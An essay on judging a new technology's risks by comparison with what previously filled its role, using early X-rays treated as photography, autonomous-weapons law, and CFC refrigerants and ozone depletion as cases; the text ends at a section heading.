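# Judging the risk of a new technology by the role it fills

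## What a role-based analogy claims about risk

People often judge a new technology by the job it takes over. Engineers compare a new refrigerant with the gases it replaces, and an employer who buys a machine to do a clerk's work tends to worry about the mistakes clerks make. In both cases, the old and the new fill the same *role*, a job that people want done, together with the rules, habits and expectations they have attached to it. An *earlier occupant* is any technology, person or institution that filled the role before. A *role-based analogy* is the argument that a new technology carries the same risks as the earlier occupants because it does the same job.

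People judge a new technology by the earlier occupants of its role because those have a track record, the newcomer has little or none, and somebody has to decide anyway. But saying that the newcomer poses "the same risks" claims both that it will do the kinds of harm that earlier occupants did and that it will do no other kinds. Many of the problems with role-based analogies start when people argue for the first claim and then act as if they had established both.

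### The argument in two columns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out an argument from analogy in three steps: a source S resembles a target T in some known respects; S has a further feature Q; therefore T also has Q or a similar feature. In a role-based analogy, the source is the technology that previously filled the role, the target is the new technology, and Q concerns harm.

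In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Her table separates two kinds of relation that talk of "similarity" tends to blur. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the source and the target, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect the features within one column, usually as cause and effect. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid's horizontal relations are correct, but how strongly they support his conclusion depends on the vertical ones, that is, on whether having a moon or turning on an axis helped bring about life on Earth.

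John Maynard Keynes had named the rows in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the list of known similarities, and the *negative analogy* is the list of known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. Q always starts out as neutral, since an arguer who already knew whether the target had it would not need the argument. When the subject is risk, the neutral rows need the most attention, partly because they are easy to leave out. People listing the features of an old technology will list what it does, but few think to include the harms it doesn't do.

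### X-rays as "the new photography"

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and published at the end of December, and newspapers across Europe had the story within days. He had sent some colleagues photographs with the paper, including one of the bones and wedding ring of his wife's hand, and readers saw X-rays as filling the camera's role. Joachim Pietzsch, in *Perspectives*, an account for the Nobel Prize website, notes that the *British Medical Journal* headed its lead article of 1 February 1896 "The New Photography". The phrase caught on, and a reviewer that year used it for medical X-ray work in a notice that *Wisdom from the past* (1971) reprints. Cattell, in *Roentgen's Discovery* (1896), expected the technique to improve much as Daguerre's slow, faint process had grown into modern photography. The media history *The invisible made visible* argues that people in those first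 years treated X-rays as an attraction and a visual medium, before medical practice had fully adopted them.

Here is the comparison roughly as an informed reader might have written it out in early 1896.

| | Photography (source) | X-rays (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Leaves an image on a photographic plate | Leaves an image on the same plates |
| | Early exposures were slow and the results faint | Exposures last from many minutes to two hours |
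| | The sitter feels nothing | An eye in the beam feels no light, heat or pain |
| Negative analogy | Uses visible light, which a lens can focus | Uses invisible rays, which no ordinary lens can focus |
| | Gives a picture of the surface | Gives a shadow of what lies inside |
| | Clothing and skin stop the light | Paper, wood and flesh let the rays through |
| Neutral, and noticed | Pictures can expose what people want to keep private | Perhaps these can too |
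| Neutral, and hardly noticed | Taking the picture does the sitter no bodily harm | Nobody had checked |

Photography threatens privacy because a picture of a person can reach people whom that person never chose. Critics of instantaneous cameras had been complaining about this for years before Röntgen discovered X-rays. The same vertical relation plausibly holds for any machine that makes pictures of people, and the public extended the worry to X-rays. According to Pietzsch, a rhymester deplored the "naughty, naughty Roentgen rays", a London company advertised X-ray-proof underclothing, and concerned citizens in New York considered legislation against X-rays in opera glasses. X-ray opera glasses could not work, because an X-ray picture is a shadow, so the tube has to stand on one side of the body and the plate or screen on the other. But people who reasoned from photography were right that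 a machine that photographs people's insides raises a question about who gets to see the pictures.

The comparison failed in the bottom row. Photographers did not burn their sitters, and this was so obvious that it hardly counted as a feature of photography. Sitters were safe because only ordinary light reached their skin, at strengths people are exposed to all day, which is again a vertical relation. X-rays damage the living tissue they pass through, and nothing in the left-hand column corresponds to that.

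Most of the target column comes from *Photographing the Unseen* (1896) by Van Rensselaer, a physician at Albany Medical College. He called the word "photography" a misnomer, but only on optical grounds: the rays are invisible, and they cast a shadow where a camera gives a true picture. He did not mention injury, even when speculating that doctors might one day use the rays on diseased tissue. He was writing within weeks of the announcement, so he may well have had no injuries to report.

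*Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) dates the first X-ray injury to within three months of the discovery of X-rays, when an experimenter tried to detect a coin through his own head and was left with a bald patch. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes, and two months after that someone reported painful reddening of the skin. Within a year of the discovery, many workers had burned their hands. Early radiographers tested their tubes by holding a hand between tube and screen, as a speaker in Bristol explained in *X-Ray Therapeutics* (1906). Skin cancers began to appear about four years after the discovery, on hands that already had chronic dermatitis.

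Agreement on the cause took longer. One writer blamed the rays themselves in 1896, but others suspected electric charges, platinum particles from the tube, ultraviolet light or ozone. According to Doll, people were generally convinced that the rays were responsible in 1900, after experiments on rats. An unsigned note, *The Deep Effects of the "X" Rays* (1897), had already offered suggestive evidence. It observed that the rays "do something more than pass idly through" the tissues, and retold the case of a man whose experiments exposed his stomach for about two hours a day. After some weeks he developed gastric symptoms. He recovered when he stopped, relapsed when he resumed, and got better again once he shielded himself with a thin sheet of lead. The old label was still in use even as injuries were reported. *Peculiarities of the X-Rays* (1897) quotes Andrew Wilson, an *Illustrated London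 News* columnist, who described skin inflammation in a doctor who had subjected himself to "the new photography" and hoped the effect might turn out to be useful.

A year later, in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (1898), Stover told a Denver medical society that a competent operator with proper apparatus ran no danger of burning anyone. He had stood with his chest a couple of inches from the tube perhaps thirty times, for fifteen minutes each, and had noticed no ill effects.

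That was poor evidence, because the cancers took years to appear. Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, collected the histories of workers who died of X-ray skin cancer and found an average of 19.5 years between starting the work and the first cancer or lost finger. They also estimate that a person who took up X-ray work in 1896 had a 10 to 25% risk of dying from it, against 1 to 2% for people who started between 1900 and 1908. The later figure comes from dividing deaths by beginners. In the United States in 1900–1903, about 118 people a year took up the work, and about 2.5 of each year's beginners later died of it, which gives 2.1%. The 1896 figure extends the calculation backwards by assuming that the number of users grew steadily, and Kemerink and colleagues call it somewhat speculative.

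We can't say that the word "photography" led to these people's injuries. Experimenters noticed the burns and published them within months, whatever they called the rays, and scientists genuinely disagreed about the cause. Stover's own comparison was with calomel, a mercury medicine that had made some patients lose their teeth, so he at least had bodily harm in mind. But anyone reasoning from cameras had reason to worry about privacy and no particular reason to examine the skin, and could learn about the risk to skin only from evidence about the rays themselves.

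### Why counting similarities fails

A case like this might lead someone to ask for more similarities before trusting an analogy. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a cruder version of this idea as a rule, which it then rejects. Under that rule, an analogy with at least one known similarity gives its conclusion some support, which increases with the number of similarities and decreases with the number of differences.

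Peter Achinstein's 1964 counterexample compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. The two relations are alike in three ways. Each holds between any item and itself. If it holds between one item and a second, it also holds between the second and the first. If it holds between the first and the second, and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. Swans of the same colour commonly live in groups, so by the rule there is some support for the idea that congruent line segments gather in groups too, which is absurd. The three similarities are real, but they have nothing to do with whether things gather in groups.

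The X-ray table has the same defect. One could keep adding rows to the positive analogy, such as darkrooms, developing fluid and prints, without learning anything about what the rays do to skin. Some differences also strengthen the conclusion. X-rays differ from light in their ability to pass through cloth, which by the rule should weaken the inference to a privacy problem, but it makes the problem worse. And some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars, which is also cold. But cold hinders life, and Mars was probably a better home for it 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and less like Antarctica.

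### What has to connect the rows

Hesse's answer was a *causal condition*, which requires that the vertical relations in the source be causal in some acceptable scientific sense, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. This condition rules out the swan example, but it is probably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and this attraction. He ended with "Let the experiment be made", and such a list justifies little more than a test.

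Paul Bartha's *articulation model*, from his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, widens Hesse's condition and adds a check. The arguer must first state how, in the source, the shared features are linked to the feature being inferred in the target. The link may be causal, but it may also be a proof, a function or a statistical association. Stating the link identifies the critical features, which are those that play a part in it. The argument passes if, as far as anyone knows, the target has at least one critical feature, and if it isn't known to lack any. The conclusion is then only *prima facie* plausible, meaning that it deserves investigation.

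In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran found this bar worryingly low, since one shared feature can be enough, but mostly accepted it because of an example about used cars. Suppose a buyer is still considering one car, and a second car shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, differs on none of them. Then she should consider the second car too. The similarity gives her enough reason to go and look at it, but not to buy it.

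Requiring people to state the link would have been useful in 1896. The natural explanation for why photography doesn't harm the sitter is that only ordinary light touches them. Everybody already knew that X-rays were not ordinary light, so the inference that X-rays were harmless would have failed before anyone was burned. But somebody who thought photography was safe because the sitter feels nothing would have found the same feature in X-rays, passed the test and been wrong. The model can therefore be no better than the arguer's understanding of the source.

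John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, doubts that any such model can separate good analogies from bad ones. *Analogy* (2011), a draft chapter for his book on inductive inference, points out that some famous failed analogies would have met a causal requirement. Heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid flows from dense regions to thin ones, and a fluid's density does cause its flow, but heat is not a conserved substance. Norton argues that there is no general principle that things alike in some ways must be alike in others. In his view, a good analogical inference rests on a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from its moving shadows, and the inference works because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows the same way there as on Earth. Saying that the moon "resembles"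 the Earth is only shorthand for this fact. The moon's depressions also resemble seas, but no such fact supported the inference that they were seas.

The privacy worry about X-rays rests on the general fact that people can pass pictures around, whatever machine made them. Concluding that X-rays are harmless would require a general fact such as "anything that marks a photographic plate leaves skin unharmed", which is false because sunlight marks plates and also burns skin.

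Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, concedes that no universal schema for analogy exists. His complaint is that for many respectable arguments Norton has the order backwards, because the covering fact is what the inquirer hopes to reach at the end. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. One guesses that the cube does the same among boxes, and one can make that guess without first possessing the general theorem. Or take the nineteenth-century physicists who supposed that atoms produce spectral lines somewhat as a tuning fork produces notes, and who therefore looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent fact to license the supposition. It failed, and it was still worth trying. (Bartha also wrote the Stanford entry, so its similar criticism of Norton is not a second opinion.)

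The two standards seem to suit different decisions about risk. Bartha's is better for deciding what to test, since an inquirer who waits for a covering fact will test too little. Norton's demand for a covering fact looks right when somebody proposes to skip a test because the new technology does the same job as the old one. A conclusion that merely deserves investigation is a reason to add a risk to the list of things to test, but a bad reason to remove one.

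### When the job itself produces the risk

On any of these accounts, doing the same job supports a conclusion about risk only if the job is what produces the risk. For example, a clerk, a bank or a computer program that keeps the books and can also move the money is in a position to steal it or send it to the wrong place. Similarly, taking pictures of people endangers their privacy whether the device is a camera or an X-ray tube. In other cases the harm comes from the material or mechanism that does the job, so the role is no guide. The damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer can't be inferred from their use in cooling refrigerators. Judging such harms requires a *cause-based analogy*, a comparison with things that share the process behind the harm, whatever job they do. For the injuries X-rays cause, sunburn would have been a better guide than the camera was.

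Other writers have described the general habit. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, remarked in the 1960s that people look at the present through a rear-view mirror. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), used "horseless carriage", an early name for the motor car, as her example of how familiar categories hide what is unprecedented. Both observations are about how people think and apply to sound comparisons as much as to bad ones. Telling sound comparisons from bad ones takes five questions, asked in order because each answer narrows what the next question has to cover.

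1. Which role does the new technology fill, and which rival roles would fit it as well?
2. What do the role's safety tests look for? These are the checks, formal or habitual, that anything filling the role has to pass.
3. What can the newcomer do that earlier occupants could not?
4. How large a harm does the record of earlier occupants rule out, and how firmly?
5. Does the newcomer share a cause of harm with anything people already understand, inside the role or outside it?

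## Writing the comparison out and trying rival roles

People often decide which role a new technology fills without noticing that they are choosing. A newspaper needs a name for it, or a lawyer needs a statute that covers it, and by the time anyone discusses risk, nobody thinks to reconsider the choice. Whoever has to judge the technology can correct for this by writing down the comparison, then writing down some competing ones and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

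### Neustadt and May's lists

The best-known method for this comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught future officials at Harvard and published *Thinking in Time* in 1986. They wanted to slow the "plunge toward action" in a crisis, a phrase of theirs quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. They told officials to sort their beliefs about the situation into what they knew, what was unclear and what they merely presumed. Whenever somebody brought up a past event, officials were to list its similarities to the present one and its differences from it. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) teaches managers the same routine as five questions. The similarities and differences are what Keynes called the positive and negative analogy, and much of the neutral analogy will end up under "unclear" or "presumed".

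Neustadt had already studied a case in which such lists would have helped. In January 1976, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978, *The Swine Flu Affair*). One recruit died, and the virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The memory of that pandemic influenced the decision to vaccinate the whole country, according to Krause (2006) in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*.

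A sheet filled in that March would have had a strong entry under "known", since the virus had passed from person to person at an army camp. It was unclear whether the virus was still spreading anywhere. The claim that it would be as deadly as the 1918 strain was a presumption, and there was at least one relevant difference, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1976 could treat with antibiotics. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people and stopped in December, after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Officials could not have learned from any list in March that the pandemic would never come, but they would have seen how much of the case for vaccinating at once, rather than storing the vaccine, was in the "presumed" column.

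Influenza does no job for anybody, so this was not a role-based analogy. For a technology, the procedure needs a line for the role at the top and a repetition at the end:

1. Write down the job in one sentence that doesn't use the old technology's name, and add the rules that people attach to whoever or whatever does it.
2. Sort beliefs about the newcomer into known, unclear and presumed.
3. List the likenesses to the earlier occupant and the differences, and note beside each one which harm it bears on, if any.
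4. State the verdict: what would people have to do, or be free to do, if they accepted this role?
5. Keep the list from step 2 and repeat the other steps with at least two rival roles.

If every role leads to the same verdict, the argument about what the technology "really is" can stop, at least for that question. If the verdicts differ, the line in the lists that accounts for the difference is the one to investigate. A rival role can be useful even if nobody adopts it. For example, someone who tried "medicine" alongside "photography" as a role for X-rays in 1896 would have had to ask about the dose.

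Groups tend to produce rival comparisons on their own if nobody stops them. Schwarz-Plaschg (2018), in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, tabulates eleven comparisons, drawn from seven sources, that came up when Austrian citizens discussed nanofood, the use in food of materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. The participants who thought of asbestos worried about long-term harm, while a comparison with medicine led to a demand for equally strict regulation. Someone else thought of "functional foods" with added health benefits and concluded that nanofood might sell well. Genetically modified food came up five times, each time to make a different point, such as one about labelling or about who would profit.

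Schwarz-Plaschg argues that contradictions among such comparisons reflect the complexity of the subject rather than muddled thinking. That seems right for a discussion group, but a regulator eventually has to make a decision and needs to know which contradictions matter.

### One weapon, four roles

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets independently, using information it has gathered and constraints that people programmed into it. The Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it finds an enemy radar and then destroys it, is one, but a simple landmine isn't, because it only responds to a preset trigger. Crootof tries four roles for such systems, each of which would bring in a different part of the law of war.

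| Role | What follows in law | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | States review the design before using it, and may use it if somebody can direct it at military targets and it causes no needless suffering | The system acts on its own, and one that learns in the field may come to differ from the one that reviewers approved |
| Combatant | The system itself must tell soldiers from civilians, and states must train it and punish violations | It has no common sense for training to build on, punishment cannot deter it, and an operator or hacker can take complete control of it |
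| Child soldier | Using one is a war crime, and the commander answers for it | The law aims to protect children from war, and machines need no such protection |
| Animal | Hardly any rules apply | Nobody can rewrite an animal's program, and there is almost no law to borrow |

Treating these systems as weapons or as combatants leads to opposite answers about whether an army may use them at all. A weapon is lawful if a person can use it in a way that spares civilians. A combatant must itself distinguish civilians from legitimate targets, and Crootof judged in 2018 that no machine could do this independently. Both answers fit the same facts about the machine. They differ on whether the law requires this judgement from the person who deploys the machine or from the machine itself, so that is the point to investigate.

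The two roles lead to the same result on criminal liability. Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous system in good faith and it unexpectedly destroys a hospital. International criminal law punishes people who act intentionally or recklessly, and this commander did neither. If the system counts as a weapon, the destruction is an accident. If it counts as a combatant, it still isn't guilty because it cannot form a criminal intention, and the commander is liable for a subordinate's crimes only if she knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Either way nobody is guilty, and the victims will probably get no compensation. Treating the system as a child soldier would make the commander answerable, but only because using child soldiers is itself a crime, and there is no such ban on autonomous weapons.

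Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the best match for autonomous weapons. They act independently and sometimes unpredictably, and nobody can teach them the law of war, so armies train them hard and use them for limited tasks. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for practice. On the battlefield the dogs went looking for Soviet tanks because they smelled familiar. Designers of autonomous weapons could learn from that story. But although the comparison fits well, it gives lawyers almost no help in deciding how to treat these weapons, because states have written hardly any rules for animals in war.

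Crootof also finds that both sides of the debate over a ban switch roles when it suits them. Campaigners for a ban treat the systems as soldiers when they argue that "killer robots" can't obey the law or show mercy, and as weapons when they argue that states could ban them as they banned blinding lasers. Their opponents treat them as weapons when they argue that armies can use them lawfully, and as soldiers when they point out that a machine won't get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits to having switched roles in her own earlier work. Switching isn't always a mistake, though. She says it may be right to treat a self-driving lorry as a vehicle when the question is the speed limit, and as a driver or employee when the question is who pays for a collision. But people who switch should explain why the role suits the question, and in the weapons debate they mostly don't.

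She concludes that states need new law. They should set standards for reviewing and training these systems and make somebody accountable for accidents; she would hold states strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The step from "no role fits" to "write new law" is the weakest part of her argument. She concedes that existing weapons law can handle most of the systems now in use, and lawyers can combine rules from different areas of law. Charlie Dunlap, whom she cites as an opponent, wants armies to follow the existing law of war strictly instead of getting a special regime for every invention. Her case on accountability seems strong, however, because neither treating a system as a weapon nor treating it as a combatant identifies a person responsible for an accident.

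States have moved slowly to regulate autonomous weapons. In November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At the close of the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still arguing by comparison, contrasting these "unpredictable" systems with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

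### Whether the chosen comparison changes minds

When Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950, he compared the crisis to the aggressions of the 1930s. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported the decision but thought the analogies false. A bad comparison can therefore accompany a defensible choice. By the 1960s, Korea had become the precedent. For *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the records of the 1965 decisions on Vietnam and interviewed officials who had taken part. He argues that a wish to contain communism explains why Lyndon Johnson intervened, but not why he showed restraint, since a much harsher bombing campaign would have fitted that wish just as well. He attributes the restraint to the comparison with Korea, where China had entered the war after American forces advanced towards its border in 1950. Officials who saw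 Vietnam as another Korea wanted to avoid provoking China again.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, had done more or less what Neustadt and May would later recommend. In a memo of October 1964 he listed the differences between South Vietnam and South Korea. South Korea had a stable government and a United Nations mandate behind its defence, and the army that invaded it had crossed a recognised border. Ball also pressed a rival comparison, with the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. Writing out a comparison doesn't compel anybody to change their mind, however, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, concluded in a memo of his own that the French case was too different to be a useful analogy.

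Officials may choose analogies to justify decisions they have already made. Khong replies that they relied on analogies in private as well as in speeches. This is some evidence against the objection, but people also rationalise in private, and a study of one war has no control group.

In an experiment reported in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy, and varied irrelevant details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War details recommended firmer intervention.

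Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and said what the city should do. The report called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others, but gave both the same statistics. The researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as tackling poverty. When the two versions differed by that single word, 71% of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, against 54% of the "virus" readers. That gap was roughly twice as wide as the one between Republicans and other participants. Most participants said the crime figures had influenced them, and very few named the metaphor. When the researchers moved the metaphor to the end of the report, they detected no effect.

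Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), adding a version without the metaphor and, in two of them, asking for people's views before they read anything. They found no framing effect. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and with updated materials they again found an influence. So a word can probably sway some readers under conditions that researchers haven't yet identified, but 17 percentage points looks like a high estimate of how many.

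None of these experiments concerned a technology, but the case for trying rival roles doesn't depend on them. Judges who classify a machine as a weapon will apply the law of weapons to it even if metaphors don't influence them.

### In defence of old categories

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued against creating new categories for new technologies at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. He said courts had decided many cases about horses, involving sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care, but a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than courses on property, contract and tort. He also thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be wrong, which would make rules tailored to those beliefs wrong too.

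Lawrence Lessig replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999, using the sale of pornography to children as one example. A shopkeeper can obey a law against it partly because he can see that the customer is a child. An internet seller in the 1990s had the same job and was under the same rule, but couldn't see the customer. The rule depended on the seller being able to do so, and nobody had thought to write that down. Lessig argued more broadly that the design of a place or a program regulates behaviour alongside the law, so a change of design can defeat a rule that nobody has repealed. The lists therefore also need to include whatever makes the old rules enforceable, and whether the new technology has it.

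Dickinson (2026) defends Easterbrook's position more combatively in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that courts should extend general law case by case and that legislatures should mostly hold off. He finds that people have responded to technologies from the printing press to the lift and the chatbot by marvelling at them, then fearing them, then legislating. He argues that legislators can't know how a technology will develop, that well-organised firms bend the rules in their own favour, and that agencies then find the rules hard to update. In his view, existing fraud law already covers fraud committed with a chatbot, so no separate law is needed. He allows that new statutes are sometimes sensible, but wants them to be rare, modest and general.

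This argument is a good one, particularly where the harm is familiar and a court can make the person responsible pay for it. But a history of overreactions can't show how often legislators reacted too late. Dickinson is also writing about American domestic law, where anyone can sue in court, and the people in Crootof's hospital have no such remedy. Extending the law case by case still requires choosing a role, because judges have to decide in every case what the new thing resembles. His programme therefore needs this step at least as much as Crootof's does.

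Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, share some of his outlook. They see nothing special about new technologies as such, and they accept stretching old law as one proper response. But they say lawyers and judges who extend a rule by analogy should spell out the analogy and keep re-examining it, or it may become entrenched. One of their examples of an argument that existing rules suffice is *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court treated a DNA swab from the mouth as the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting.

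The outcome of that case depended on which of two roles the swab filled. Police had arrested Alonzo King for assault, and his swab matched the evidence from an unsolved rape. Police can take a swab to identify a person in custody without suspecting him of anything further, but they ordinarily need grounds for suspicion to search for evidence of another crime. Five justices called the swab identification. Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the police already knew who King was. The majority also relied on laboratories testing only stretches of DNA that did not reveal a person's genetic traits. That entry in the "known" column could stop being true, and later lawyers could still cite the ruling without redoing the comparison.

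### Signs of a badly chosen role

The easiest failure to spot is an assessment that considers only one role. The similarities and differences it lists may all be accurate, but a reader still can't tell whether another role would have changed the verdict. Mentioning a rival role only to dismiss it in a sentence is not much better. The rival should get its own lists of similarities and differences, preferably written by someone who thinks that role fits.

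It also helps to ask who proposed the role and what they gain from its rules. Uber told European courts that it ran an information service connecting riders with drivers, which would have given it some protection from national taxi licensing. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona, whose members had paid for their licences, said Uber was a transport company. In December 2017 the European Court of Justice looked at what Uber controlled, including the maximum fare, and decided that it was providing transport. Crootof reports that critics accuse armies of avoiding legal review in a similar way, by presenting a new weapon as a minor modification of an approved one.

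Someone with a stake in a technology may still choose the right comparison for it. Schwarz-Plaschg values analogies as a way of exploring a technology, but she also describes them as instruments of persuasion that people use to justify funding and regulation, and she doubts that anyone's imagination is free of interests. Those interests do matter when deciding who should have to produce the rival comparison. Crootof and Ard point out that if the rules start out permissive, the people harmed by a technology have to campaign to change them, whereas if the rules start out precautionary, the people who profit from it do. Whichever group is larger, poorer or harder to organise will find it harder to correct a mistake, so its preferred comparison should be heard before anyone settles the role. Campaigners can gain from a frightening role much as sellers gain from a lenient one, so a person who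 hears that nanotechnology is the new asbestos has as much reason to ask for a second comparison as a person who hears a seller's reassuring one.

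## Checking which harms the role's safety tests look for

A role's safety tests may be formal requirements, such as the studies a regulator demands, or informal habits, such as sniffing for a leak. People mostly add a test after an earlier technology in the role has hurt someone, so the tests are good at preventing a repeat of old accidents. But a new technology that works differently may cause a harm that nobody has thought to test for, so it can pass every test and still be dangerous.

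The second step in judging a newcomer is therefore to list the tests and write beside each one the past harm that prompted it. Each test also rests on assumptions about who might get hurt, where, and how soon. Writing those assumptions down makes it easier to ask whether the newcomer could hurt someone else, or the same person years later, while passing every test. A *new category of harm* is a kind of harm the tests were not designed to detect, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

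### What refrigerants had to pass in 1930

A refrigerator moves heat from its cabinet into the room by evaporating a liquid inside the cabinet and compressing the vapour outside it. The fluid circulates in closed pipes, which sometimes leak. Before 1930 the usual fluids were ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and Invention & Technology calls the machines that used them extremely dangerous. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide attack the eyes and lungs, although their smell drives people out of the room. Methyl chloride has only a faint smell and can also catch fire. In 1929 doctors in Chicago reported deaths among people whose home refrigerators had leaked it.

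General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a better refrigerant. In the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, recalled that the work began with a written specification. To pass its safety tests, the new gas could not be flammable, poisonous or irritating. The gas was also not supposed to be expensive.

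| Requirement | Harm behind it | Whom the test protects, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Not flammable | Fires from leaking gas | People in the building, at once |
| Not toxic | Poisoning, especially by methyl chloride | Whoever breathes the gas, within hours or days |
| Not irritating | Injuries to eyes and lungs from sulphur dioxide and ammonia | People in the room, at once |

Every row covers a harm to someone near the machine soon after a leak. Nobody had asked what happened to the gas after it left the building, and there had been little reason to ask with the old refrigerants.

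Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne made a series of compounds containing carbon and fluorine and tested each for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to Invention & Technology. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), which is a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and sold it as Freon. By luck, they first used their only pure bottle of a key ingredient, and the product did not harm the test animals. The impure ingredient gave off toxic gases, according to Salem Press. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled some of the gas and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

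Freon was a real improvement by that specification. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, credits CFCs with making it safe to refrigerate food and medicine on a large scale. Families no longer had to worry that a leaking refrigerator would poison them in their sleep.

### How the gas reached the ozone layer

In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), F. Sherwood Rowland lists the three processes that normally clear a gas from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water. Oxygen-rich air slowly oxidises almost anything with a carbon-hydrogen bond, such as methyl chloride.

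Hydroxyl radicals in the air destroy most of the methyl chloride that leaks from a refrigerator. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide dissolve readily in water, so they sting wet eyes and lungs, and rain removes them from the air. CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve and contain no hydrogen, so they escape breakdown by sunlight in the lower atmosphere, removal by rain and attack by hydroxyl radicals. The old refrigerants were dangerous in a kitchen partly because they were reactive, but their reactivity also kept most of what leaked from travelling far. When Midgley replaced them with unreactive CFCs, he removed both that danger and that limit on their spread.

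A CFC molecule therefore drifts about for decades until it happens to rise above about 25 kilometres. Most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up and absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Above most of that ozone, the ultraviolet is strong enough to break the CFC and free a chlorine atom. For Midgley's compound, the reaction is:

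CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then goes through two further reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding these two together and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

These reactions remove one ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom that might have formed another. The chlorine atom is then free again, so it acts as a catalyst and can destroy more ozone. Occasionally it reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride, which temporarily stops it from destroying ozone. But Rowland estimates that a reaction with ozone is about a thousand times more likely, and that each chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

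Without catalysis, CFCs would have destroyed very little ozone. In 1971 a trillion molecules of northern air contained about 70 molecules of CFC-11, a compound related to Midgley's that has three chlorine atoms, and roughly 300,000 molecules of ozone. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, the CFC-11 could remove 210 of the 300,000, or 0.07%. At 100,000 ozone molecules per atom, it could in time destroy 21 million, or seventy times the amount present. The actual loss is far smaller because sunlight keeps making ozone and CFCs break up slowly. The difference between the two calculations helps explain why Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina, as Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* reports, at first thought the effect negligible but changed their minds once they had worked out the second reaction.

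### "No conceivable hazard"

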